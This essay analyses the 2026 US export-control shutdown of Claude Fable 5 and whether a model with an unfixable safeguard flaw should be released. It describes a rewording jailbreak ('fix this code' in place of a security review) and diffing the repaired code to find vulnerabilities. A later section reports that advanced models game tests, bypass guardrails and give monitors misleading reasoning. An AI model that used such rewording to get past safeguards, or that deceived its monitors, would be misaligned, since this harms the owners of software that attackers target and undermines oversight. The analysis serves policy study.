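# Does an Unfixable Flaw in an AI Model's Safeguards Mean the Model Should Not Be Released?

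## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Claude Fable 5 is a large language model that answers questions, writes text and code, and carries out long computer tasks with little supervision. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that developed it, released it publicly on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US Department of Commerce ordered export controls on it after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards meant to prevent its use for hacking. By that night, Anthropic had switched the model off for all customers worldwide. It returned on July 1. In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) describe the order as the first to explicitly limit the release of a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its day, by the US government.

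An outside expert who read Amazon's findings concluded that Fable 5 could not be fixed and put back on sale the way a faulty product normally is, because any repair would make the model worse at protecting computers. If she was right, someone has to decide whether to offer the model with the flaw still in it.

### Vulnerabilities, jailbreaks and classifiers

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use to break into the program or damage it. An exploit is code, or a procedure, that uses a vulnerability. For example, if a website passes whatever a visitor types into its search box straight to its database, that is a vulnerability, and a string of characters that makes the database print out every customer's password is an exploit. Security staff and criminals do much of the same work because both search for vulnerabilities, whether to repair them or to write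 exploits. Skills of this kind are dual-use, meaning they are useful for both attack and defence.

A model that programs well is usually good at this work too, and developers try to block the dangerous part of it with safeguards. A flaw in a model's safeguards lets users obtain behaviour the developer meant to block. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past the safeguards. A narrow jailbreak may unlock only a single kind of answer, while a universal one unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviour with one technique.

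Classifiers do much of the blocking in Fable 5. These are smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and stop those they classify as dangerous. A classifier can mistakenly let a harmful request through or block a harmless one, which is a false positive. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains how the company trades one error against the other. It sorts requests into those that look plainly benign, ambiguous or plainly harmful. A request to find vulnerabilities is ambiguous because it clearly concerns cybersecurity but may well come from a defender, while a request to build a chain of exploits is plainly harmful. The classifiers block both ambiguous and harmful requests, as well as some that are probably harmless, which form a safety margin. With this margin, users lose some legitimate answers, but fewer harmful requests get through. For Fable 5, the company made the margin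 much larger than at any earlier launch.

Because of the margin, a user who gets past the classifiers may obtain only something that was never very dangerous. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. It distinguishes this from a narrow harmful jailbreak, which extracts a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak, which gives access to a whole class of dangerous behaviours.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

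In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Anthropic offered the model only to selected organisations, through a programme named Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair vulnerabilities in their own software before attackers found them. Giving a model only to vetted users is called a restricted release. On June 9 Anthropic launched two successors together, Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners and Claude Fable 5 for everyone.

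Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, according to Anthropic's launch post. When a Fable user sends a request that the classifiers connect with hacking, with biology and chemistry, or with distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one), an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is notified. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that in the rest Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. Fable 5 therefore has the hacking skills that had kept the April model out of general release, and only the safeguards prevent the public from using them.

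Those safeguards had several layers, an approach that Anthropic calls "defense in depth". The company trained the model to decline dangerous requests and ran the classifiers on top. It also began to keep business customers' data for 30 days so that it could search past traffic for patterns of misuse. Before the launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the system under a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting weaknesses, and found no universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a brief initial session. Anthropic conceded in the same post that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was likely impossible, and said it aimed to make them so slow and costly that it could catch attackers before they used one at scale.

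According to accounts from Anthropic's side, the government knew that the model was coming. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* that it had announced the release date to officials several times and that nobody had objected. In a Reuters report published by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment.

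### From the release to the shutdown

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, making it one of the company's largest investors. In the days after June 9, Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards and found a jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan report that they promptly notified Anthropic. It is unclear why they ran the tests. Amazon may have acted on its own, but an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for its view of the new model (Nolan 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

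The matter reached the White House on Thursday, June 11, almost by accident according to Herrera and Nolan. They report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was on a call with officials about something else when he mentioned what his team had found, and the officials advised him to raise it with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him. Axios's sources describe a more deliberate approach, in which Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report. They say at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. A month later Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee that the department's action "wasn't based on a phone call" but on its own evaluation of the risks (S&P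 Global, 2026).

Accounts of what happened on Friday, June 12, conflict. Officials told Axios that they spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, says that the administration told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was not a serious risk and refused to fix it. A source at Anthropic does not recall any such talks that morning, and says that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, cited a "national security threat" without details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Amodei did speak with officials at some point on Friday, and he argued that the bypass was narrow. It is unclear whether Anthropic had a real chance to repair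 the model before the order, because nearly all the witnesses are anonymous and Sacks was speaking for the administration.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It was a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Export lawyers call this type an "is informed" letter, and the department uses it to notify a single company that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5, or to give any foreign person access to them, anywhere in the world. Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would get hold of the models.

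The order allowed American citizens to keep using Fable 5, but in practice they lost access too because of a rule about "deemed exports". US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even if that person is in the United States. The order therefore covered foreign residents of the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone. It had done so for both models by about 10 p.m. Its other models stayed available.

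### The return

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday. Herrera and Nolan write that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday, with the controls still in force. On Thursday, June 18, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a joint method for judging how dangerous future jailbreaks are.

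The government first relaxed the restrictions on June 26. In a second letter, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for users on an approved list and for Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list held more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned first, to users the government had approved, while Fable 5, the heavily guarded version for the general public, remained unavailable. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reports that by the next day some agencies had cleared Fable 5 as well, but the Pentagon and the National Security Agency had not yet agreed.

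Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, eighteen days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on July 1. Anthropic had added another classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but it also produces more false positives in ordinary programming work.

### What the Amazon researchers did

Amazon's report was not public, and at the time of the shutdown Amazon would not confirm that it had tested the model. The fullest description comes from Katie Moussouris, founder and chief executive of Luta Security, who set up the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. Anthropic sent her the report privately and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic, in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, that Anthropic was not paying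 her. But Anthropic had selected her, and she believed that she was the only outside expert who had seen the report. The colleagues who signed an open letter against the controls with her had not read the report.

Her account is in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source code with known CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities) and new code in which they had deliberately planted vulnerabilities. They asked the models to "review the code for security issues", and Fable 5 refused. When they changed the request to "fix this code", Fable 5 produced patches. The researchers then turned the output, in several manual steps, into scripts that test whether the patches work.

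The new wording got a different response, although the task had hardly changed. To repair a vulnerability, the model first has to find it. Kahn (2026) points out in *'Fix this code'* that an attacker could therefore find vulnerabilities by submitting a program they want to break into, asking for a repair, and looking at what the model changed.

Anthropic's description broadly matches Moussouris's but differs in some details. In its June 12 statement, the company mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and left out the planted ones. The omission matters somewhat because a known vulnerability may have been in the model's training data, while the model has to discover one that researchers have just invented. A larger difference is that Moussouris's post includes no exploits, only scripts for testing patches, whereas Anthropic wrote on June 30 that in one case Fable 5 had produced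 code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

The two descriptions may well refer to the same thing. A natural way to test a patch is to try the attack and see whether it still works, and Moussouris said in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) that the test scripts "could be turned into proof of concept code", meaning a small exploit that shows a vulnerability is real. But in her account people convert the scripts over several stages, while in Anthropic's the model wrote the demonstration. Without the report, an outsider cannot tell how much of the work the model did.

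They also disagree about what to call the finding. Anthropic accepts that the researchers got past a safeguard, but considers it a minor jailbreak. It says they reached into the safety margin and obtained routine defensive work that weaker models could also do in its tests. Moussouris denies that it was a bypass at all. She argues that defenders need a model that can repair a file, explain the repair and write a test for it, and that a model that does these things is working as it should. The sources who spoke to Axios about Amazon's call considered the finding far more serious, saying the researchers had reached portions of the Mythos model that threaten national security.

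Moussouris wrote that the behaviour in the report "cannot meaningfully be fixed, and any attempt would only weaken the model for defense." In her view, the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, so anything that stops the model from answering them also makes it worse at fixing programs and checking that the fixes work. She considered the flaw unfixable because every fix would take away something that legitimate users need. A flaw can also be unfixable because no known method closes it. Anthropic has separately acknowledged that it is probably impossible to make any model fully proof against jailbreaks.

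The administration had told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. An official who held to that demand and accepted Moussouris's judgement would have to insist on removal, but Moussouris herself concluded that the government should lift the controls. If a flaw cannot be fixed, or cannot be fixed without unacceptable drawbacks, should the model not be released?

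## The case that a model with an unfixable flaw should stay unreleased

David Sacks set out the government's case in a post on X on June 13, the day after the order. He described Fable 5 as Mythos with guardrails, and said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way around them. By his account, the administration asked Dario Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, "reluctantly" imposed the controls when Amodei declined, and wanted to lift them as soon as Anthropic had patched the flaw. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, Sacks also rejected the company's defence that the bypass was narrow. He wrote that Anthropic had itself lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, and that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious.

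Most of this case rests on the description of Fable 5 as Mythos plus guardrails. Such a model is only as safe as its guardrails, and Amazon's researchers had apparently bypassed them. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, made a similar argument. It wrote that if people can easily jailbreak the safeguards, Fable 5 could present foreseeable national security risks, large enough that they could prompt government intervention if another technology posed them.

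It matters whether officials would have accepted a change that blocks the technique Amazon reported, or only guardrails that nobody can get around. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts in which officials insisted on the latter. An administration official quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) came close to the same standard, complaining that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway: "They came to every fork in the road and took the wrong fork." Every developer knows that any model could be jailbroken, since no known method stops all jailbreaks. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* therefore treats the complaint as a sign of how little the officials understood the technology.

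Sacks said the issue should be "easily resolved", so he must have had the smaller repair in mind, and the dispute did end with that repair. *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) cites a US official who said that two federal bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency, rejected Anthropic's first changes as not good enough. Anthropic made further fixes, and agency heads gradually approved them. But the new classifier targets the one technique in Amazon's report, and Anthropic wrote on the day the controls ended that it expected people to find more jailbreaks.

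The officials who forced the withdrawal therefore seem to have believed that Anthropic could repair the model. They did not argue that it should stay offline because repair was impossible. That argument requires combining their demand with Katie Moussouris's judgement that no acceptable repair exists. It holds if fixing and withdrawing the model are the only acceptable choices, and its defenders have to explain why they are.

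### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The flaw gives users access to a dangerous capability.
2. The flaw cannot be closed.
3. Nothing else keeps the resulting harm to a tolerable level.
4. The harm that remains is greater than the benefit of releasing the model.
5. Therefore, the developer should not release the model.

Showing that a flaw is unfixable establishes only the second premise. If no developer could ever stop a chatbot from giving away the endings of films, nobody would keep it off the market for that reason. But a flaw that let a beginner shut down a power grid would justify pulling a model immediately, even if engineers expected to fix the flaw within days.

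A permanent flaw increases the potential harm from both releasing a model and withholding it. If engineers are working on a repair, withholding the model deprives users of it for only a few days or weeks. If no repair will ever come, the risk lasts for as long as the model is on sale, but withholding it means users lose everything it would have done for them. Officials should therefore be more reluctant to order a permanent halt than a two-week pause.

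In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials firmly assert that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. If so, the flaw was about as dangerous as a flaw in Fable 5 could be. But this contradicts both Anthropic's and Moussouris's accounts of the Amazon report, which describe fairly routine defensive work. FOX Business offers no evidence for the claim beyond the officials' word, and Moussouris had at least read the report.

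The officials mostly assumed that nothing else would contain the harm. But besides blocking, Anthropic uses monitoring that is meant to catch attackers whom the classifiers miss. Someone who wants the model withdrawn because of a flaw in one safeguard has to show that the others would fail too.

There are decent reasons to doubt those other layers. Monitoring past traffic catches misuse only after it happens, and an attacker who has obtained one working exploit can keep using it after Anthropic has closed the account. An attacker can also switch to another narrow jailbreak when one stops working, so the fact that nobody has found a universal one is less reassuring than it sounds. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* warns that limited jailbreaks are still dangerous when aimed at high-risk fields, but it proposes faster reporting and urgent repair and does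 not call for withholding models.

One official hinted at another way to contain the harm, telling Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration to make sure that the government's own national security systems were hardened enough. This is a reason to delay release until the likely targets have strengthened their defences. After that it no longer applies, even if the model still has the flaw.

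Officials said least about whether the harm outweighed the benefit. A White House official told Axios that innovation was the administration's "number one priority" but that "our hands were tied", which treats the danger as decisive without weighing it against the benefit. Sacks, who had defended the order against Fable 5, soon made that comparison himself. By late June, the White House had also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to delay the broad rollout of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), Sacks then warned against restricting access to America's most advanced models, because the country was in a race and the way to win was to favour innovation. He evidently did not want such restrictions to become a general rule.

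The second premise has a further problem. If a repair would make the model worse for defenders, as Moussouris held, an official can reply that Anthropic should then make it worse. The result is a weaker model on the market instead of no model, which is roughly what happened in July, when Fable 5 came back with a classifier that interrupts more ordinary programming work. The choice between tolerating a flaw and withholding the model is unavoidable only when nothing would close the flaw, even a fix that made the model much worse. The clearest example is that determined users will always find some jailbreak, which is true of every company's models.

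### Safeguards as the condition of release

People who want such a model withheld can appeal to Anthropic's own reasoning. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, which makes it "uniquely attractive to malicious actors". It said that Fable 5's safeguards keep it from offering attackers such unique abilities. Release therefore depended on those safeguards working. If they fail, Anthropic's earlier decision to keep these abilities from the public applies again. The Decoder recalls that Amodei warned in 2023 that a jailbreak "could be life or death" if someone used it to get past safety protocols in fields such as biology.

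But Anthropic's condition for release was a level of risk comparable with models already in use, not perfect safeguards. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic claimed that its layers of defence together had reduced the risks of Fable 5 to that level. By that measure, a jailbreak matters when it raises the risk above what those other models already pose, which it doesn't do if it extracts only what they would give anyone who asks.

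In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi raises a good rejoinder to this in order to answer it. If a bear escapes its cage and eats two flowers, the problem is that it escaped, even though the meal was harmless. Amazon's researchers may have obtained only simple vulnerabilities because the code they gave the model contained simple ones. An attacker using the same wording might have obtained vulnerabilities that only a model this strong can find.

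The blogger agrees that near misses often deserve this treatment, especially in AI safety, but thinks nothing had gone wrong in this case and proposes an experiment to test this. It would use valuable real-world software, still unpatched, in which Mythos found and exploited a vulnerability that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. People who don't know where the vulnerability is would attack the software, some through Fable 5 with the Amazon technique and others with the two weaker models. If the Fable users did better, that would show that the technique releases something dangerous.

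In its published comparison, Anthropic gave weaker models the vulnerabilities from Amazon's report and found that they could identify them too, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that Amazon's results were unremarkable, but much weaker evidence about what the same technique would have got Fable 5 to do on harder code. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but a sceptic can fairly ask how hard anyone had tried to find any.

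### The burden of proof

When the evidence is this thin, the decision depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. If officials must show that a flaw is dangerous before they can stop a release, Fable 5 should have stayed online in June, because the public case against it rested largely on anonymous claims. If the developer must instead show that the flaw is tolerable, the model should have stayed offline until Anthropic had done so.

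The main reason to put the burden of proof on developers is that they have the means to meet it. Anthropic has the model without safeguards, records of how people use the version with them, and staff to run experiments on both, while almost everyone else was arguing about a report they had never seen. Anthropic also has a financial interest in the answer. Herrera and Nolan note that the company had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed paperwork to list its shares. Governments usually require a manufacturer to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, and someone who thinks a Mythos-class model is comparably dangerous will want the same rule for its release.

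OpenAI applied this standard to itself in August. It slowed the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's own framework for dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Another reason is that releasing a model can harm people who had no say in it. Fable 5's customers choose to use it and get something in return, but if a criminal uses it to encrypt a hospital's records, the hospital and its patients have made no such choice. According to Herrera and Nolan, Scott Bessent took charge of the government's response to Mythos largely because attacks with it could threaten the global financial system. Nearly everyone with a bank account is exposed to that risk, even if they have never used AI. People generally think that someone who imposes a risk on others should meet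 a higher standard than someone who takes a risk alone. However, withholding a model can also harm people who had no say. If defenders would have used Fable 5 to repair the hospital's software, withholding it takes that protection from the patients without their consent.

Even some of the order's harshest critics accept a limited version of the burden. thezvi considers the government's justification nonsense but still thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when officials asked and argued with them afterwards. This is partly for political prudence and partly because a later request may be far better founded, and by then companies should be in the habit of complying first. On this view, the developer carries the burden during an emergency, and officials have to produce their evidence once it ends.

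The standard of proof matters as much as who has to meet it. Amazon's researchers found a new jailbreak wording within days of the launch, despite long testing beforehand. No amount of testing can prove that a model has no undiscovered jailbreak, so requiring that proof would amount to banning release. It is reasonable to ask a developer for narrower evidence from tests that outsiders can repeat. The tests should show that the known flaws do not give attackers the model's most dangerous abilities and that finding a more serious flaw would be slow and expensive.

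No written standard of this kind existed in June. Multiple sources told FOX Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test case for the president's new executive order on AI. But thezvi points out that the order's testing process was not due to take effect until July 31. Anthropic accepts in principle that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It objected that blocking a release should require a process set out in law and based on technical facts, and by its own account it had received only verbal evidence as of June 12.

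### Whether the standard would halt every release

Anthropic's most quoted reply was that applying the government's standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers." Anthropic describes the standard as recalling a commercial model because someone has found a narrow potential jailbreak. Every model has narrow jailbreaks, so no company could release a model under this standard, and Anthropic expects readers to find that unacceptable and reject the standard.

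The reply succeeds against a rule that any flaw is disqualifying. If officials insisted on guardrails that nobody can bypass, they asked for something no developer can deliver. They certainly did not ask it of every developer. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that in April the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout the dispute.

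One official explained the difference to Axios, saying that the administration did not view other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. Under that rule, a model with flawed safeguards would be barred from public sale only if it were as dangerous as Mythos. Anthropic's reply does not address this narrower rule, which in June 2026 would have stopped Fable 5 but not other companies' products.

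The reply regains some of its force over time, however, because the official's bar is based on capability, and competitors' models get more capable too. Once every leading company has a model above the bar, and every model has some jailbreak, a rule against flawed models above the bar would stop each new frontier release after all. This could have happened soon. Less than two weeks after the order, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

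A better rule would depend on what people can obtain through the flaw. A model with dangerous abilities could stay on sale if the flaw exposed only its harmless ones, but would have to be withdrawn if it exposed the dangerous ones. Anthropic's reply doesn't refute this rule, even when every company's models are above the bar, unless all of them have flaws that expose dangerous abilities. In that case, a halt might be the right response. Under this rule, Fable 5 should have stayed online if Anthropic was right about what Amazon's researchers obtained, and the order was justified if the officials who spoke to FOX Business were right.

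CNAS recommends a similar approach, in which the government would assess how severe each jailbreak is and match its response to the severity. For the model itself, the options are patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly, admitting only users who have verified their identity and, as the strongest measure, cutting off public access. The government could still withdraw a model, but an official would have to explain why the milder measures would not be enough.

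OpenAI's experience suggests that caution about severe capabilities need not stop releases altogether. The company released GPT-5.6 in stages. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports a memo in which chief executive Sam Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, though he went along with it. Astra is stronger evidence because OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the "critical" threshold in cybersecurity. The company still announced on September 1 that it would soon release Astra broadly, limiting its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A defender of strict withholding would answer that this only repeats the Fable 5 arrangement, in which safeguards keep the public from using abilities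 that the model still has.

### Doubts inside the companies

Anthropic's reply also depends on the assumption that a halt to new releases would be plainly unacceptable. By November, some of the people who build frontier models no longer assumed this. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that many employees had stopped believing the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Researchers had no technical solution for controlling these models. Some insiders thought one could be found, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

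The main worry in these accounts is that the model itself may escape control, without a malicious user jailbreaking it. Companies train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating on the tests, sometimes by bypassing safety guardrails. Researchers used to catch this by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The sources said that the most advanced internal models now show less of that reasoning, and in some cases produce a misleading version for whoever is monitoring them.

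In both cases, the argument for withholding the model is that it is dangerous and nobody knows how to fix it. The argument is stronger here in one respect, because excluding malicious users would not remove the danger. But withholding the model does not remove it either. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Mills's article supports this point, since she attributes some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, to unreleased models.

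It is hard to tell how widespread these doubts are, because the sources are anonymous and "many employees" could mean a majority or a vocal minority. Both companies have at least conceded that caution may slow them down. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. Some of those who spoke to Mills want the companies to keep their most capable models internal for good and sell products built with them, in science and mathematics for example, without giving outsiders direct access to the models.

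## The case that the flaw is a defensive skill

Katie Moussouris, the outside expert who read Amazon's report, rejects the premise of the argument for withholding Fable 5. She thinks the researchers obtained a defensive skill rather than a dangerous ability that the safeguards had blocked.

### Finding, fixing and testing

In her June post for Luta Security, she starts her argument from the loop that defenders run every day, in which they find a bug, fix it and test the fix. In the earlier example of the website with a vulnerable search box, a defender reads the code, notices the mistake and rewrites the line so that the database treats the visitor's words as plain text. The defender then types in the string that used to print out every customer's password. If nothing comes back, the repair works. This test is itself a small attack, but a defender who skips it is trusting a patch that may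 not work.

Amazon's prompt, "fix this code", asked for a repair. The model had to find the vulnerability before it could fix it, and the test scripts checked whether the fix worked. Moussouris concludes that Anthropic cannot train the model to refuse such requests without making it worse at repairing programs, because the model has no separate attacking skill to remove instead.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) makes the same point about programming in general. He argues that models that write code also fix bugs, and that security bugs are the most important ones for them to fix. This extends the argument beyond security specialists, because most people who ask a model to fix their code don't know whether it contains a vulnerability. If the model fixed crashes but not vulnerabilities, they would publish insecure programs without knowing it.

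The skill is somewhat easier to divide than Moussouris suggests, though, because a developer can block some defensive requests and allow others. Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues", which is just as defensive a request as "fix this code". Anthropic had already blocked part of the loop, at least when users asked for it by name, and many security professionals still wanted the model back. Her claim is strongest in its narrowest form, that a model must be able to find vulnerabilities in order to repair them.

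### Why wording does not reveal purpose

Suppose two people paste the same open-source file into Fable 5 and write "fix this code". One maintains the program and wants to publish a correction, and the other plans to break into a company that runs it. Both get the same answer but differ in what they do with it, so a classifier that reads only requests and answers has to treat them the same way.

Asking users to explain themselves does not help much, because an attacker can write "I maintain this program". Requiring proof of ownership would miss some defenders, since volunteers regularly repair open-source code that belongs to someone else.

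The wording of a request reveals more about intent when the request is clearly harmful or clearly harmless. A classifier can reasonably block a request for a chain of exploits against a particular hospital. For requests in between, it may just be reacting to vocabulary. Fable 5 refused the prompt that mentioned security and accepted the one that did not, so an analyst who described the job accurately would have got less help than an attacker who had learned the neutral phrase.

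### The open letter

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised an open letter against the controls. The letter appeared on a website called "Free Fable" and was addressed to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director (Defense One, 2026). The signatories asked the government to lift the controls on both models. They also asked it to commit to an "open, scientific and transparent process" for judging AI risks (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI*).

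The signatories included Moussouris, the computer scientist Paul Vixie, Sophos chief executive Joe Levy and Veracode co-founder Chris Wysopal. Others worked at Adobe, Nvidia, Zoom and Google, or taught at universities. Early reports give different totals because the letter stayed open for new signatures. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported over 40 on Sunday evening, June 14, while Defense One reported "30-plus" and dated the letter to Monday. Kahn reported about 100 on Monday afternoon. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* gives more than 120, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) gives nearly 150 by Tuesday.

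Stamos also worried about the effect on other companies. "They've set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research," he told Axios. If developers expect to be punished for models that can find vulnerabilities, they may remove abilities that defenders already use.

The letter says that the order took the best models away from defenders, but also that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. These claims are hard to reconcile. If other models are nearly as good, defenders lose little by switching to them. If Fable 5 is much better, an attacker who gets past its safeguards may gain more. Both claims can be true if Fable 5 is much better at programming overall but the behaviour Amazon obtained is commonplace. Most of the signatories had not read Amazon's report, though, so they could judge the model's usefulness better than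 the flaw's danger.

### The Wassenaar precedent

Moussouris had seen export controls affect defenders before. In 2013, the 41 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use technology, added tools connected with "intrusion software" to their control list. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) traces the change to the Arab Spring, when it emerged that repressive governments were using Western surveillance software to spy on dissidents. Britain and France negotiated the new controls to restrict the trade in such software.

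The definition covered software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, if it could also either extract or modify data, or change a program's normal course so that the program carried out outside instructions. The countries controlled the tools for generating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

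Defenders use many of the same techniques. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, objected that the definition of intrusion software equated a technique with only one of its uses. Their examples include Detours, a Microsoft software library that intercepts a running program and changes what it does. That fits the definition, but developers use Detours to patch vulnerabilities and monitor programs.

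The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published its version of the controls in 2015. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* would have required licences for proprietary research on vulnerabilities and exploits, and for penetration-testing products, which security staff use to attack a network and find its vulnerabilities. The bureau evidently suspected that the rule might harm legitimate research, since it asked companies whether it would.

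When the WannaCry worm spread across the world in 2017, defenders needed to exchange technical analysis across borders quickly. Moussouris later wrote in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* that export paperwork under the 2013 wording could have delayed such a response for days or even weeks. The wording also threatened vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher who finds a vulnerability reports it to the people who can fix it.

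The bureau received almost 300 comments on its draft, and the United States returned to Wassenaar to renegotiate instead of adopting it. Moussouris joined the talks as a technical expert. The other countries rejected narrower language in December 2016 but accepted it a year later. The new language limited the software controls to tools for "command and control" of intrusion software and exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyberattack response from the technology controls. Hinck notes that legitimate security tools used for neither purpose might still fall under the broad definition. According to *Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Revised*, the American version took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

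This history partly supports Moussouris, because it shows that a rule targeting a technique can easily catch defenders and can take years to correct. But the countries kept the controls in a narrower form. The American version, in the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), permits exports to most destinations without an individual licence, subject to limits on who receives the tools. The permission does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tools to interfere with a computer system without its owner's authorisation.

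The American rule therefore looks at who the user is and whether the owner has agreed. A request to "fix this code" includes neither fact. An exporter can ask its customers for this information, but a public chatbot answers people it can't identify. The Wassenaar exemptions are a good argument for protecting defenders' access, but they support a system in which defenders identify themselves at least as strongly as they support a release to everyone.

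Moussouris also cites the 1990s, when the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. As a result, she writes in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, browsers and web services shipped with weak encryption, which made it easy for attackers to steal data. This comparison is less exact than the one with Wassenaar, because strong encryption mainly protects the data of whoever uses it, while a model that finds vulnerabilities can find them in anyone's code.

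### A repair shows where the vulnerability was

Kahn objected that an attacker can have someone else's program repaired and see what changed. thezvi describes doing this with a diff, which lists every line that differs between the two versions.

Attackers can already study official security updates in this way, but those updates also protect the users who install them. When Fable 5 repairs a program privately for an attacker, the program's maintainers may not know that the vulnerability exists, so the intended victims have no update to install.

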